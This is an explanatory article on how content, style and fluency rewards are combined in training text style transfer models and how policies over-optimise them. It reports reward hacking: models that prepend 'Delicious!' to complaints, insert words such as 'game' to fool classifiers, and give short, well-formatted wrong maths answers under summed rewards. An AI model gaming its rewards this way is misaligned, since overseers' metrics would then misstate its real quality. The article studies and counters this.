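# Over-optimising automatic scores in text rewriting: how content, style and fluency rewards are traded off and gamed

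## Rewriting text without correct answers: the task and its three scores

Text style transfer is the task of rewriting a text in a target style while keeping its content, such as making an informal message formal or a modern sentence Shakespearean. It is a natural language generation task, like machine translation and summarisation, and many of its methods come from translation.

Restaurant reviews are the usual test case. *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of rewriting "The food is disgusting" as "The food is delicious". The rewrite must still be about the food, express the opposite opinion, and read as normal English.

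With many such before-and-after pairs, training would be simple, since the model's parameters could be adjusted to make the correct rewrite of each input more probable. Collections of pairs, known as parallel corpora, exist where people had another reason to write the same thing twice. *Text Style Transfer* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes 30,000 sentence pairs that researchers scraped from modern translations of Shakespeare's plays, such as "he slew thy kinsman" and "he killed your relative". But diners do not write both a positive and a negative review of the same meal. *RT-SFT* (Liu and Koehn, 2026) lists only a handful of styles with parallel data, including Shakespearean English, formality, biblical prose, medical writing for experts and lay readers, and the removal of toxic language. A pair also records just one good answer. "The food here is wonderful" would serve as well as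 "The food is delicious", but a model trained or graded against the second sentence gets little credit for producing the first.

Unpaired text is plentiful, so most research starts with a set of negative reviews and a separate set of positive ones. One approach encodes a sentence as a list of numbers meant to hold its content without its style, then decodes it in the new style. The separation often fails, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2019) warn in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* that such a model may turn "The food is delicious" into "The movie is bad". Another approach creates pairs from unpaired text. Liu and Koehn translate stylish sentences into Chinese or German and back, which weakens their style, and then train a model to restore it.

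Another approach, the subject here, uses no paired examples. In *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020) point out that the field's usual automatic measures need only the input and the output. A program can therefore grade any attempt at rewriting "The food is disgusting" without a correct answer to compare it with, and the grade can serve as a reward in training.

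### What goes into each score and what comes out

The style score usually comes from a classifier, a model that researchers train on labelled sentences to tell one style from the other. It takes in the rewrite alone, without the source. Luo and colleagues use the probability that the classifier assigns to the target style:

$$R_s = P(s_y \mid y')$$

Here $y'$ is the rewrite and $s_y$ the target style. "The food is delicious" might get 0.98 for "positive", and an unchanged "The food is disgusting" 0.02. Liu and colleagues take the logarithm of this probability, which heavily penalises rewrites with a probability near zero. For evaluation, researchers more often report accuracy, the share of rewrites that the classifier assigns to the target style. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and found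 that the two most common classifiers were TextCNN and fastText, both small by current standards. Larger classifiers label more reliably. In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020), the language model RoBERTa-large reached 90.4% accuracy on held-out Shakespeare data, against 83.5% for a small convolutional network.

The content score compares the rewrite with either the source or a human-written reference. The most common version is BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared runs of words. When "The food is delicious" is compared with its source, three of its four words match, as do two of its three word pairs and one of its two triples, but the single four-word run does not. BLEU takes the geometric mean of those four fractions and penalises outputs that are too short. Because one fraction is zero, the whole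 score is zero, unless the software smooths zero counts or pools counts over a whole test set. These settings can change the score, but Ostheimer and colleagues found no paper on style transfer that specified them fully.

Embedding similarity compares meanings instead of matching words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence, arranged so that similar meanings lie close together. Liu and colleagues average the embeddings of the word pieces in each sentence, take the cosine of the angle between the two averages (1 means the same direction) and adjust the result for differences in length. Gong, Bhat and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus*, use word mover's distance, which measures how far the words of one sentence must travel through the embedding space to reach the words of the other. They flip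 its sign so that closer sentences score higher, and divide by sentence length.

Luo and colleagues measure content by reconstruction. They train a second model to rewrite in the opposite direction, and their content score is the probability $P(x \mid y')$ that this backward model assigns to the source $x$ when it receives the rewrite $y'$. If the source is "The food is disgusting", the backward model has a fair chance of recovering it from "The food is delicious" but very little chance from "The movie is great".

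Fluency scores mostly rest on perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or word piece) given the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises those probabilities over a sentence of $L$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and there is no upper limit. Liu and colleagues subtract the rewrite's perplexity from the source's, so the reward is positive when the rewrite is more predictable than the source. Krishna and colleagues instead use a grammaticality classifier, which they trained on sentences that people had judged for acceptability. It labels one sentence at a time as acceptable or not.

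Fluency gets the least attention of the three. In the review by Ostheimer and colleagues, 77 of the 89 papers scored style automatically, 66 scored content and 45 scored fluency. Researchers also disagree on how to measure each one. The same papers used 23 different measures of style, 35 of content and 34 of fluency. Only 15 of the 35 content measures had ever been compared with human judgement.

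### Training on a score

Training needs a single number, so researchers combine the scores into a composite reward, for example as a weighted sum. Using this reward to train the model is difficult. Ordinary training computes how a tiny change in each parameter would change the result, but the model picks whole words, and no tiny change turns "disgusting" into a slightly more positive word. Many scores, including BLEU, also have no slope that training can use.

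Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by trial and error. The text-generating model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, writes several rewrites of the same input. The scoring programs grade each one. An update then makes the high scorers more probable, and the cycle repeats with new inputs. The oldest recipe for the update is REINFORCE, which Luo and colleagues write as

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\, \nabla_\theta \log P(y'_k \mid x;\theta)$$

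The left side is the direction in which to move the parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected reward. On the right, $K$ is the number of sampled rewrites, $R_k$ is the reward of the $k$-th, and the last factor is the direction that would make that rewrite more probable. Each rewrite's direction is weighted by its reward. The calculation doesn't use the derivative of the reward, so any program that returns a number can provide the reward.

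Newer methods keep this core and make it more stable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) describes it, compares each sample's reward with those of the others for the same prompt, using the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the policy produces three rewrites of "The food is disgusting": "The food is delicious" with a reward of 0.9, "The movie is great" with 0.5, and an unchanged copy with 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.22. The rewrites are about +1.4, −0.5 and −0.9 standard deviations from the mean, so the update makes the first more likely and the other two less likely. The copy gets the largest penalty because this reward scored it lowest, but a reward that gave more weight to content could have scored it highest.

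Left alone, this process can carry a policy a long way from normal language. The usual restraint is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtract it from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

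The policy is $\pi$, the model it started from is $\rho$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gave "The food is delicious" a probability of 0.01 and the policy now gives it 0.20, the logarithm of the ratio is about 3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty lowers the rewrite's reward by 0.3.

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the term. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward is still valid. In their style experiments, where human judges rated only the style of a continuation, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Under the penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form:

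$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Text that the starting model would almost never write stays rare unless its reward is very large. The penalty therefore works well against gibberish but less well against text that is already likely under the starting model and that the reward overrates.

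### The datasets, and whether sentiment is a style

Four datasets recur throughout this literature. The table gives the training sizes that Liu and colleagues report, except for Shakespeare, whose size comes from Krishna and colleagues.

| Dataset | Rewriting task | Training sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | negative to positive reviews of restaurants, and back | 177,000 negative, 266,000 positive |
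| Amazon | the same for product reviews | 279,000 negative, 277,000 positive |
| GYAFC | informal to formal answers, and back | 52,000 of each (family and relationships section) |
| Shakespeare | modern English to Shakespeare's, and back | 37,000 in all |

The Yelp labels are based on star ratings, with more than three stars counted as positive and fewer than three as negative. For Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus (GYAFC), human writers produced formal versions of informal sentences. GYAFC and the Shakespeare set both contain paired sentences, but researchers who study training without pairs use the pairing only for evaluation.

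A style classifier learns its dataset's definition of that style. In *Casual as an Anchor*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran a conventional classifier over the roughly 100,000 "formal" sentences in GYAFC, and it labelled 91.1% of them formal. They then had GPT-4o re-examine 1,000 of the sentences under a stricter definition based on hedged, impersonal phrasing, and only 98 passed. Most people would not want a chat answer to meet that definition, but human raters in the original GYAFC study also gave the formal rewrites an average of only 0.38 on a scale from −3 to 3. "Formal" in this dataset means something closer to "tidier than the original", so a policy rewarded by a GYAFC classifier learns to tidy text.

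A more basic objection to treating sentiment as a style is that changing it changes the meaning, as when "The food is disgusting" becomes "The food is delicious". Krishna and colleagues hold that a style-transferred sentence should be a paraphrase of its source. They therefore class changing the sentiment as a different task, attribute transfer, and leave sentiment datasets out of their experiments. They also argue on practical grounds that writing assistance, text simplification and disguising an author's identity all require the meaning to be preserved. Hu and colleagues concede that sentiment transfer arguably changes the meaning, but note that the field defines style by its data, so any attribute that labels a corpus can count as a style, and the same algorithms run on all of them.

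Krishna and colleagues have the stronger argument about terminology, but the sentiment datasets remain central because so much of the evidence on reward training comes from them. These datasets also change what the content score should measure. The ideal formality rewrite keeps the whole meaning, while a sentiment rewrite must keep everything except the opinion. For this reason, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, define content preservation as keeping the content that the requested change does not account for. BLEU and embedding similarity do not exclude the requested change from the comparison.

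### The task with current language models

Large language models can now turn "The food is disgusting" into praise on request, without being trained for the task. Research, including work on reward training, has moved on to finer control, unusual styles and longer texts. In *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026) try to control the degree of a style, such as "positive" as opposed to "very positive". They fine-tune a language model on artificial pairs, then train it with reinforcement learning. The rewards are a classifier score, a score for typical vocabulary and embedding similarity to the source, with no separate reward for fluency. On readability, their system came up to 64% closer to the target level than the models they compared it with, including GPT-4o-mini, but the training reward also included the readability formula used to calculate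 that figure. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies GRPO to whole stories in a given author's style, with rewards for style, content and completeness.

Scoring methods have changed less than the models they score. Liu and Koehn (2026) still evaluate with BLEU and a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The main alternative is to ask a language model for a rating. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared such ratings with human ones. For style in English sentiment transfer, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's (1 would be perfect agreement), against 0.51 for a classifier's. For content, GPT-4's correlation was 0.42, lower than the 0.54 for plain embedding similarity but well above BLEU's 0.24. When the task was removing toxic language from English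 text, GPT-4 did better than embedding similarity on content, 0.46 to 0.28. Newer models may judge better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but these results give no reason to treat a language model's rating as the truth about content.

### Trade-offs and gaming

Every score in this section is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. Over-optimisation means raising a proxy past the point where the real quality stops improving or starts to fall. Ziegler and colleagues saw signs of it when they trained a model to continue passages from books in a positive tone, using a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward. The further they let the model move from its starting point, the higher the reward rose and the less natural the text became. In a separate comparison, people preferred text from a model trained on human ratings to text from the classifier-trained model in 77% of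 cases. Some of that gap may only mean that a classifier of product reviews works poorly on fiction.

Optimisation can go wrong in two ways that call for different responses. One is a trade-off, in which one score rises while another falls. Luo and colleagues tested a system that replaces each Yelp review with a similar sentence of the opposite sentiment. It reached 96.0% style accuracy but a BLEU of only 2.9 out of 100 against human references. Another system scored 42.3 on BLEU but, according to the classifier, changed the style only 8.7% of the time. The trade-off is visible when both scores are reported. The conflict may come from the task as much as from the scores. Pauli and colleagues found that human ratings of style and content were negatively correlated for sentiment rewrites (−0.34) but positively correlated for formality rewrites (0.39).

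In gaming, a score rises because the output exploits a flaw in it, and the loss may not show in any score. Suppose a policy rewrites "The food is disgusting" as "Delicious! The food is disgusting". The first word may be enough to change the classifier's result, the content score stays high because the source is almost intact, and the perplexity hardly changes. Liu and colleagues trained a model that arrived at nearly this solution on Yelp. Changing the weights can fix a trade-off, because the scores still reflect what the policy is giving up. It helps much less with gaming, where the fix has to start with someone reading the output or with a held-out metric, one not used in training or selection.

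## How separate scores become one training reward

A style score and a content score can move in opposite directions within a single training run. In *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, Pang and Gimpel (2018) tracked a sentiment model's style accuracy, and the embedding similarity between its outputs and their sources, as it trained on Yelp. They also recorded how the model rewrote one complaint, "the host that walked us to the table and left without a word".

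| Passes through the data | Output | Style accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "the food is the best and the food is the ." | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 3.3 | "the owner that went to to the table and made a smile." | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 7.5 | "the host that walked through to the table and are quite perfect!" | 0.58 | 0.81 |

At first the model wrote generic praise, which the classifier rated as positive. As the model got better at reproducing its input, its outputs kept more of the original content, but the classifier rated fewer of them as positive.

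Better training can reduce the conflict between the two scores. When Pang and Gimpel added training objectives, such as a check that the original could be recovered from the rewrite, similarity rose from 0.719 to 0.805 while accuracy stayed at 0.818. But once a model can no longer improve both scores together, the formula for the composite reward determines how far one score should fall to raise the other.

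### The formulas in use

Let $c$ be the content score and $s$ the style score, both between 0 and 1. The simplest composite reward, which Deng and colleagues used, is a plain sum:

$$R = c + s$$

They then standardise the total across the attempts at each input. This changes the size of the reward but not the trade-off between content and style.

A weighted sum, $R = w_c c + w_s s$, lets one score count more than the other. *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) was an early paper to use one, combining simplicity, relevance and fluency. The weights can be misleading because their effect depends on the scale of each score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran, 2022) rewards each token separately, with weights of 2.0 for style, 1.0 for content and 0.5 for fluency. Its style reward runs from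 −0.5 to 0.5 and its content reward from −1 to 1, so doubling the weight on style only gives the two the same range.

On Yelp, Liu and colleagues weighted similarity by 20 and the logarithm of the style probability by 2. Doubling the style probability, whether from 0.02 to 0.04 or from 0.49 to 0.98, therefore adds about 1.4 to the reward, as does a gain of 0.07 in similarity. The team chose these weights partly by reading outputs, because settings with higher automatic scores did not always get better ratings from human judges.

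Luo and colleagues use a weighted harmonic mean:

$$R = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{c \cdot s}{\beta^2 c + s}$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.5, which makes the formula equal to $1/(0.8/c + 0.2/s)$. Content therefore has four times the weight of style.

The last common choice is a product, $R = c \cdot s$, often with fluency as a third factor. *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization* (Liu and May, 2024) attributes the plain product of all three scores to STEER, a style-transfer system from 2023. *Keep it Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) uses a product to train a model that simplifies news articles. The geometric mean, $\sqrt{c \cdot s}$, ranks outputs in the same order as the product.

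### How much style a gain in content is worth

Suppose a policy can raise its content score slightly by losing some style. The loss of style that would leave the reward unchanged, per unit of content gained, is the ratio of the reward's two slopes:

$$-\frac{ds}{dc} = \frac{\partial R/\partial c}{\partial R/\partial s}$$

The table shows this calculation for each formula, then for a policy with a content score of 0.3 and a style score of 0.9.

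| Formula | Style worth losing per unit of content | At $c=0.3$, $s=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | $w_c/w_s$ | the same at every level |
| Product or geometric mean | $s/c$ | 3 |
| Harmonic mean | $(s/c)^2$ | 9 |
| Luo and colleagues' harmonic mean | $4(s/c)^2$ | 36 |

When the scores are added, a gain in style offsets an equal loss of content, even if the policy has already destroyed nearly all the content. Multiplying them means that a small percentage gain in content offsets the same percentage loss of style. Of the three methods, the harmonic mean requires the largest gain in the stronger score to offset a small loss in the weaker one.

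The protection can become extreme if one score is always small. Luo and colleagues' content score is the probability of reconstructing the whole source. If the backward model gives each word of a four-word source a probability of 0.5, $c$ is about 0.06. In the formula as written, halving the style probability from 0.98 to 0.49 would then lower the reward by less than 2%.

Luo and colleagues' results on Yelp show how much the choice of formula can matter. They report the geometric and harmonic means of accuracy and BLEU, and readers can calculate the arithmetic means from the same two columns. These scores are averages over a test set, which can hide what happens in individual sentences, but the formulas work the same way for a single output.

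| System | Accuracy | BLEU | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 96.0 | 2.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| Unpaired | 64.9 | 37.0 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 47.1 |
| UnsuperMT | 95.4 | 44.5 | 70.0 | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| DualRL | 85.6 | 55.2 | 70.4 | 68.7 | 67.1 |

Unpaired removes the emotional words and adds new ones. Its arithmetic mean is barely higher than that of the retrieval system, which replaces each review with an existing one and so loses almost all the content. The formula also affects the gap between the top two systems. DualRL, Luo and colleagues' own system, leads UnsuperMT by less than half a point on the arithmetic mean and by 6.4 points on the harmonic mean. Human rewrites reach only 74.0% accuracy with the same classifier, so all these formulas reward accuracy beyond what a good rewrite needs.

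*Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer* (Sancheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) compares six versions of a model that makes informal sentences formal. The version trained without rewards had a BLEU of 0.263 and a style accuracy of 0.774. Adding only a style reward changed these to 0.240 and 0.801, while adding only a content reward changed them to 0.272 and 0.749. With both rewards combined in a weighted sum, the scores were 0.259 and 0.772, almost the same as without rewards.

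The other two versions received the rewards one after the other, and the later reward had more influence. Training on style and then content gave 0.286 for content and 0.723 for style, while the opposite order gave 0.227 and 0.817. Sancheti and colleagues chose between the versions using half the harmonic mean of the two scores, which ranks style-then-content first of the six and content-then-style last. Adding the two scores instead swaps those positions.

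### Where each scale begins

Formulas that give more weight to the lower score, such as the product and the harmonic mean, do not always pick the better text. For the three stages of Pang and Gimpel's model, accuracy and similarity sum to 1.52, 1.47 and 1.39. Their products are 0.57, 0.54 and 0.47, and their harmonic means are 0.74, 0.73 and 0.68. All three measures are highest for the first stage, when the model turned a complaint about a host into "the food is the best and the food is the".

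Averaged word embeddings probably give a fairly high similarity to almost any two restaurant reviews, so a similarity of 0.65 may mean that hardly any of the content has survived. Multiplying the scores treats it as if nearly two-thirds had.

Pang and Gimpel's own formula subtracts a minimum from each score before multiplying:

$$GM = \Big([100\,\text{Acc}-63]_+ \cdot [100\,\text{Sim}-71]_+ \cdot \min\{[97-\text{PP}]_+,\,[\text{PP}+37]_+\}\Big)^{1/3}$$

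PP is perplexity, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. The perplexity term is highest at a perplexity of 30 and falls as perplexity moves away from 30 in either direction. It falls at lower perplexities because very predictable outputs tend to be strings of common phrases with no meaning. Only the middle stage is above both of the other minimums (0.63 for accuracy and 0.71 for similarity), so the first and last stages score zero.

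Pang and Gimpel set the formula's four constants by asking annotators which output was better in each of 300 pairs. The formula agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs, but it may agree less often on outputs from other kinds of systems. Pang and Gimpel proposed it for choosing between models and used a weighted sum in training.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) uses ideas from economics to make a similar case for thresholds in training rewards. In a linear sum, several slightly positive scores can hide one that is unacceptably low, and improving a score that is already satisfactory raises the reward as much as improving one that is far too low.

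### Training with sums and products

Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024) tested the two formulas directly in *MORL-Prompt*. They trained a policy to write prompts that make GPT-2 turn modern English into Shakespeare's, with rewards for content, style and positive sentiment. Replacing the average of the three rewards with their product raised content from 19.6 to 34.6 out of 100, while style fell from 79.3 to 57.8 and sentiment from 38.3 to 35.1. The policy lost about 1.4 points of style for each point of content it gained. That trade lowers a plain average, but at the starting scores it would increase a product, as would any loss of up to about four points of style per point of content.

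The choice of formula made almost no difference on German-to-English translation. Two of the three rewards both measured closeness to a reference translation, so there were fewer trade-offs to make. Jafari and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by the product of the rewards and measured success with the same rewards used in training. Their results show that the product balances the rewards better, but not that readers prefer the text.

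The problems that summing rewards can cause are easier to see in reasoning tasks, where answers are right or wrong. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on mathematics problems with an equal sum of rewards for correctness, format and length. In five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards under a sum but would earn nothing if the rewards were multiplied.

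Multiplying rewards instead of adding them helps more on some tasks than others. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trains models that reason about images, with rewards for the decision to think at length, the reasoning and the final answer. Multiplying these rewards instead of adding them raised the score on the MathVision benchmark from 46.1 to 49.4. *Self-Harmony* (2025) compared a product with a sum whose weights matched each component's influence in the product. The final results were similar, though the model trained with the product learned slightly faster at first. A product probably helps most when a policy can easily score well while failing on one component.

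Multiplying scores can also hide a weak one. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 have a product of about 0.41, which is higher than the 0.34 from three scores of 0.7. This matters for Liu and May's method, which samples several rewrites of each sentence and trains the model to prefer the one with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. With a plain product, the preferred rewrite can preserve the meaning less well than the rejected one. When this happens often, training makes the model worse at preserving meaning.

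Their remedy is to raise each score to a power, with $f$ for fluency:

$$R = s^{\alpha} \cdot c^{\beta} \cdot f^{\gamma}$$

The rate of exchange between style and content becomes $(\beta/\alpha)(s/c)$. Before each round of training, they count how often the winner has the lower score on each quality and adjust the powers accordingly. On a collection of 11 styles, the plain product scored slightly higher overall than the weighted version, but its meaning similarity fell severely. The overall measure was also a plain product, so gains in the other scores could offset that loss. The weighted version kept the three scores much closer together, but it helped little on GYAFC, where balanced rewrites are easier to produce.

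### When one factor is near zero

When scores are multiplied and one is very small, improving another barely changes the reward. If the content score is 0.01, raising the style score from 0.2 to 0.9 adds only 0.007 to the product, whereas it would add 0.7 to a sum. A policy that starts out poor at one task therefore learns little about the other.

GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the spread of rewards within each group, which enlarges small differences. This also enlarges noise, and it doesn't help when every sample scores exactly zero.

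Some designs often give a reward of zero. Laban and colleagues multiplied their component scores because a product drops sharply when any one score does. They also included two checks that set the whole reward to zero, one for outputs shorter than 0.6 times or longer than 1.5 times the original, and one for outputs that introduce a new name. They began with the standard training method, which compares two outputs for each input, but in up to 30% of cases the two received similar rewards, which left little to learn from. Comparing four, six or eight outputs made training better and more stable.

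Another solution is to keep every factor above zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), on mathematical and other step-by-step reasoning, multiplies its reward by a term $(1-\lambda r)$ for each kind of undesirable step, where $r$ is the share of such steps. Since $\lambda$ is below 1, no single fault can reduce the reward to zero. *Mosaic* (2026), on agents that work across several sessions, uses multiplication when the attempts at a task earn different outcome rewards, and adds a separate term only when they all earn the same.

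Taking logarithms also restores the signal, because the slope of $\log c + \log s$ with respect to content is $1/c$, which is steepest when the content score is lowest. This sum ranks individual outputs in the same order as the product. But reinforcement learning maximises an average over many outputs, and an occasional score near zero lowers an average of logarithms far more than an average of products. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) proves that maximising the expected logarithm and maximising the expected product can require different policies. In its example, rewards multiply along a sequence of steps. One choice gives a total of 4 and has the higher expected logarithm, while the alternative has the higher expected product.

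### A sum that works like a logical AND

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a formula from the goal that an output should be good in every respect. Their reward models learn from pairs of outputs in which a person has marked the better one. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one output to another is $\sigma$ of the first output's reward minus the second's, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

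Wang and colleagues call an output good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference output. The probability of being good is then $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$. Under a KL penalty, the best policy reweights the starting model by the exponential of the reward. To reweight it by the probability of being good, the reward must be the logarithm of that probability. With several properties, the probabilities multiply if the judgements are independent, so their logarithms add:

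$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Each term rises almost in a straight line well below the reference, so a poor output still gets a useful signal, and levels off above the reference. Suppose one output has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their untransformed rewards have the same sum. With the transformation and a penalty strength of 1, training favours the balanced output by a factor of $0.81/0.45$, or about 1.8.

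They tested this on a small version of the language model PaLM 2, training it to be both helpful and harmless. An output counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of up to 191 samples.

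The advantage appeared when the policy had moved only a little from its starting point, and Wang and colleagues attribute this early advantage to the AND effect. It grew as the policy moved further and the raw sum's win rate declined. In separate tests with one reward at a time, the transformed reward also made the policy less likely to write answers as lists or tell people to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models overrated. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the smaller ones and may share some of their errors.

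The result assumes that the reference is a sensible standard for each prompt and that the judgements are independent for any given output. In the tests on helpfulness, applying the logarithm and $\sigma$ without a prompt-specific reference made results worse than leaving the reward unchanged. Pauli and colleagues found that style and content ratings are negatively correlated across sentiment rewrites, but this does not contradict the independence assumption, because the correlation is across different outputs.

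For text style transfer, the logarithm of a classifier's probability can go directly into the formula. Cosine similarity would first have to be converted, using human judgements, into the probability that a reader would find the content intact, because a similarity of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of that.

### Outputs that score well on everything

If a bad output beats a good one on every score, no way of combining the scores helps. The table gives invented scores for the trick of putting "Delicious!" in front of an unchanged complaint.

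| Rewrite | Content | Style | Sum | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is delicious" | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| "Delicious! The food is disgusting" | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The second rewrite gets the higher reward under every formula, whatever the weights or powers, because the reward always rises when one score rises and the other does not fall.

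Wang and colleagues' transformation reduces the benefit of pushing a score far beyond the reference. This helps against tricks that depend on extreme scores, but less against a trick that only needs both scores to be good. Liu and May used the weighted product and still found repetition and invented details in some outputs. They took this as a sign that their reward model did not fully capture what they wanted.

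## Gaming the style classifier

Putting "Delicious!" in front of a complaint fools a style classifier because the classifier learns to use any word that helps tell its two sets of training sentences apart. Some of these words express an opinion, while others just happen to be more common in one set. In the Amazon dataset, Liu and colleagues counted the word "game" 7,548 times in negative training reviews and only 58 times in positive ones. The two sets are almost equal in size, so a review containing the word is about 130 times as likely to be negative as positive. Few openly critical words are likely to be stronger evidence of a negative review.

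Treating the word "game" as a sign of a negative review is sensible when sorting existing reviews, because an Amazon review in this dataset that mentions a game is probably negative. The rule fails when the classifier's output becomes a reward, because a policy can put "game" into any sentence. The classifier's test accuracy doesn't measure this weakness, because the test sentences come from the same source as the training sentences. A policy produces sentences that no reviewer would write, and each update moves it towards those the classifier overrates.

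Liu and colleagues made this search especially efficient. To compute the style reward, they fed the classifier, at each position, an average of the embeddings of all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the policy gave each word. A tiny change in the policy then slightly changes the style score, so ordinary training can calculate which words would raise the score most instead of finding them by trial and error.

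### One word in front of a Yelp review

Their policy was GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, far weaker than current models. They first trained it to produce rewrites from which it could recover the source, then trained it on the rewards. One version had no fluency reward and no discriminator (a model trained to distinguish rewrites from real sentences, described below). This version learned to put a strongly emotional word at the start of the sentence and change little or nothing else.

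A related version, trained with BLEU as its content score, gamed the classifier in the same way. It turned "just a frozen patty cooked like a home one" into "great a frozen patty cooked like a home one". The repaired model wrote "just a great patty cooked like a home one", which is grammatical.

| Yelp model | Style accuracy | Accuracy without the first word | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
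| Before reward training | 91.7 | not reported | 392 | 18.7 |
| Gaming model | 95.2 | 58.4 | 353 | 20.7 |
| Repaired model | 94.2 | 88.2 | 292 | 20.7 |

The gaming model improved on its starting point in style accuracy, perplexity and BLEU, which here measures overlap with human rewrites, and its BLEU matched the repaired model's. Only deleting the first word of every output showed how much of its accuracy depended on that word. Accuracy after the deletion was still 58.4%, compared with 4.1% for unchanged copies of the source, which suggests that many outputs also changed something later in the sentence.

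### Games and phones on Amazon

On Amazon reviews, the policy exploited the fact that some product words are more common in reviews of one sentiment than the other. To make positive reviews negative, it replaced their nouns with "game". For example, it changed "oven" to "game" in "I made beef bolognese in the oven and it turned out wonderfully". To make negative reviews positive, it used "phone", which is more common in positive reviews, so a warning not to waste money on "these jeans" became a warning about "these phones".

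None of the 500 positive test reviews contained "game". Human writers used the word once when they rewrote those reviews, and the policy used it 291 times. Two earlier systems, B-GST and Tag&Gen, used it 55 and 69 times. Liu and colleagues had warned that methods like these run the same risk, because they treat unevenly distributed words as signs of style or rely on a fixed classifier.

The model that gamed the classifier had a style accuracy of 83.2%, compared with 62.2% for the repaired model. To check whether the problem was specific to one type of classifier, Liu and colleagues also trained a BERT classifier on the same data.

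| Amazon rewrites | fastText accuracy | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 43.0 | 51.3 |
| Repaired model | 62.2 | 57.6 |
| Gaming model | 83.2 | 70.4 |

The reward came from a small convolutional network, but the noun swaps that the policy learned from it also fooled fastText and BERT. Scoring with BERT reduced the gaming model's lead from 21 points to about 13 but didn't change the ranking. Classifiers trained on the same biased data learn much the same bias even when their architectures differ, so their agreement is weak evidence that a rewrite has the right style.

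Both classifiers also gave the human rewrites the lowest scores. A policy that wrote as those people did would fail the fastText test more than half the time, and training would push it away from good writing. Human raters also disagreed with the classifier. Tag&Gen had a much higher automatic accuracy than the repaired model (79.9% against 62.2%), but they rated its style slightly lower (1.98 against 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 3).

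### Two repairs and their costs

For Yelp, Liu and colleagues added an adversarial discriminator, which learns to tell the policy's outputs from real sentences. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The policy rewrites a batch of reviews.
2. The discriminator trains on those rewrites, labelled as generated, and on real reviews, labelled as real.
3. The policy's reward includes the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator assigns to "real".
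4. The policy updates, and its new outputs become training data for the discriminator.

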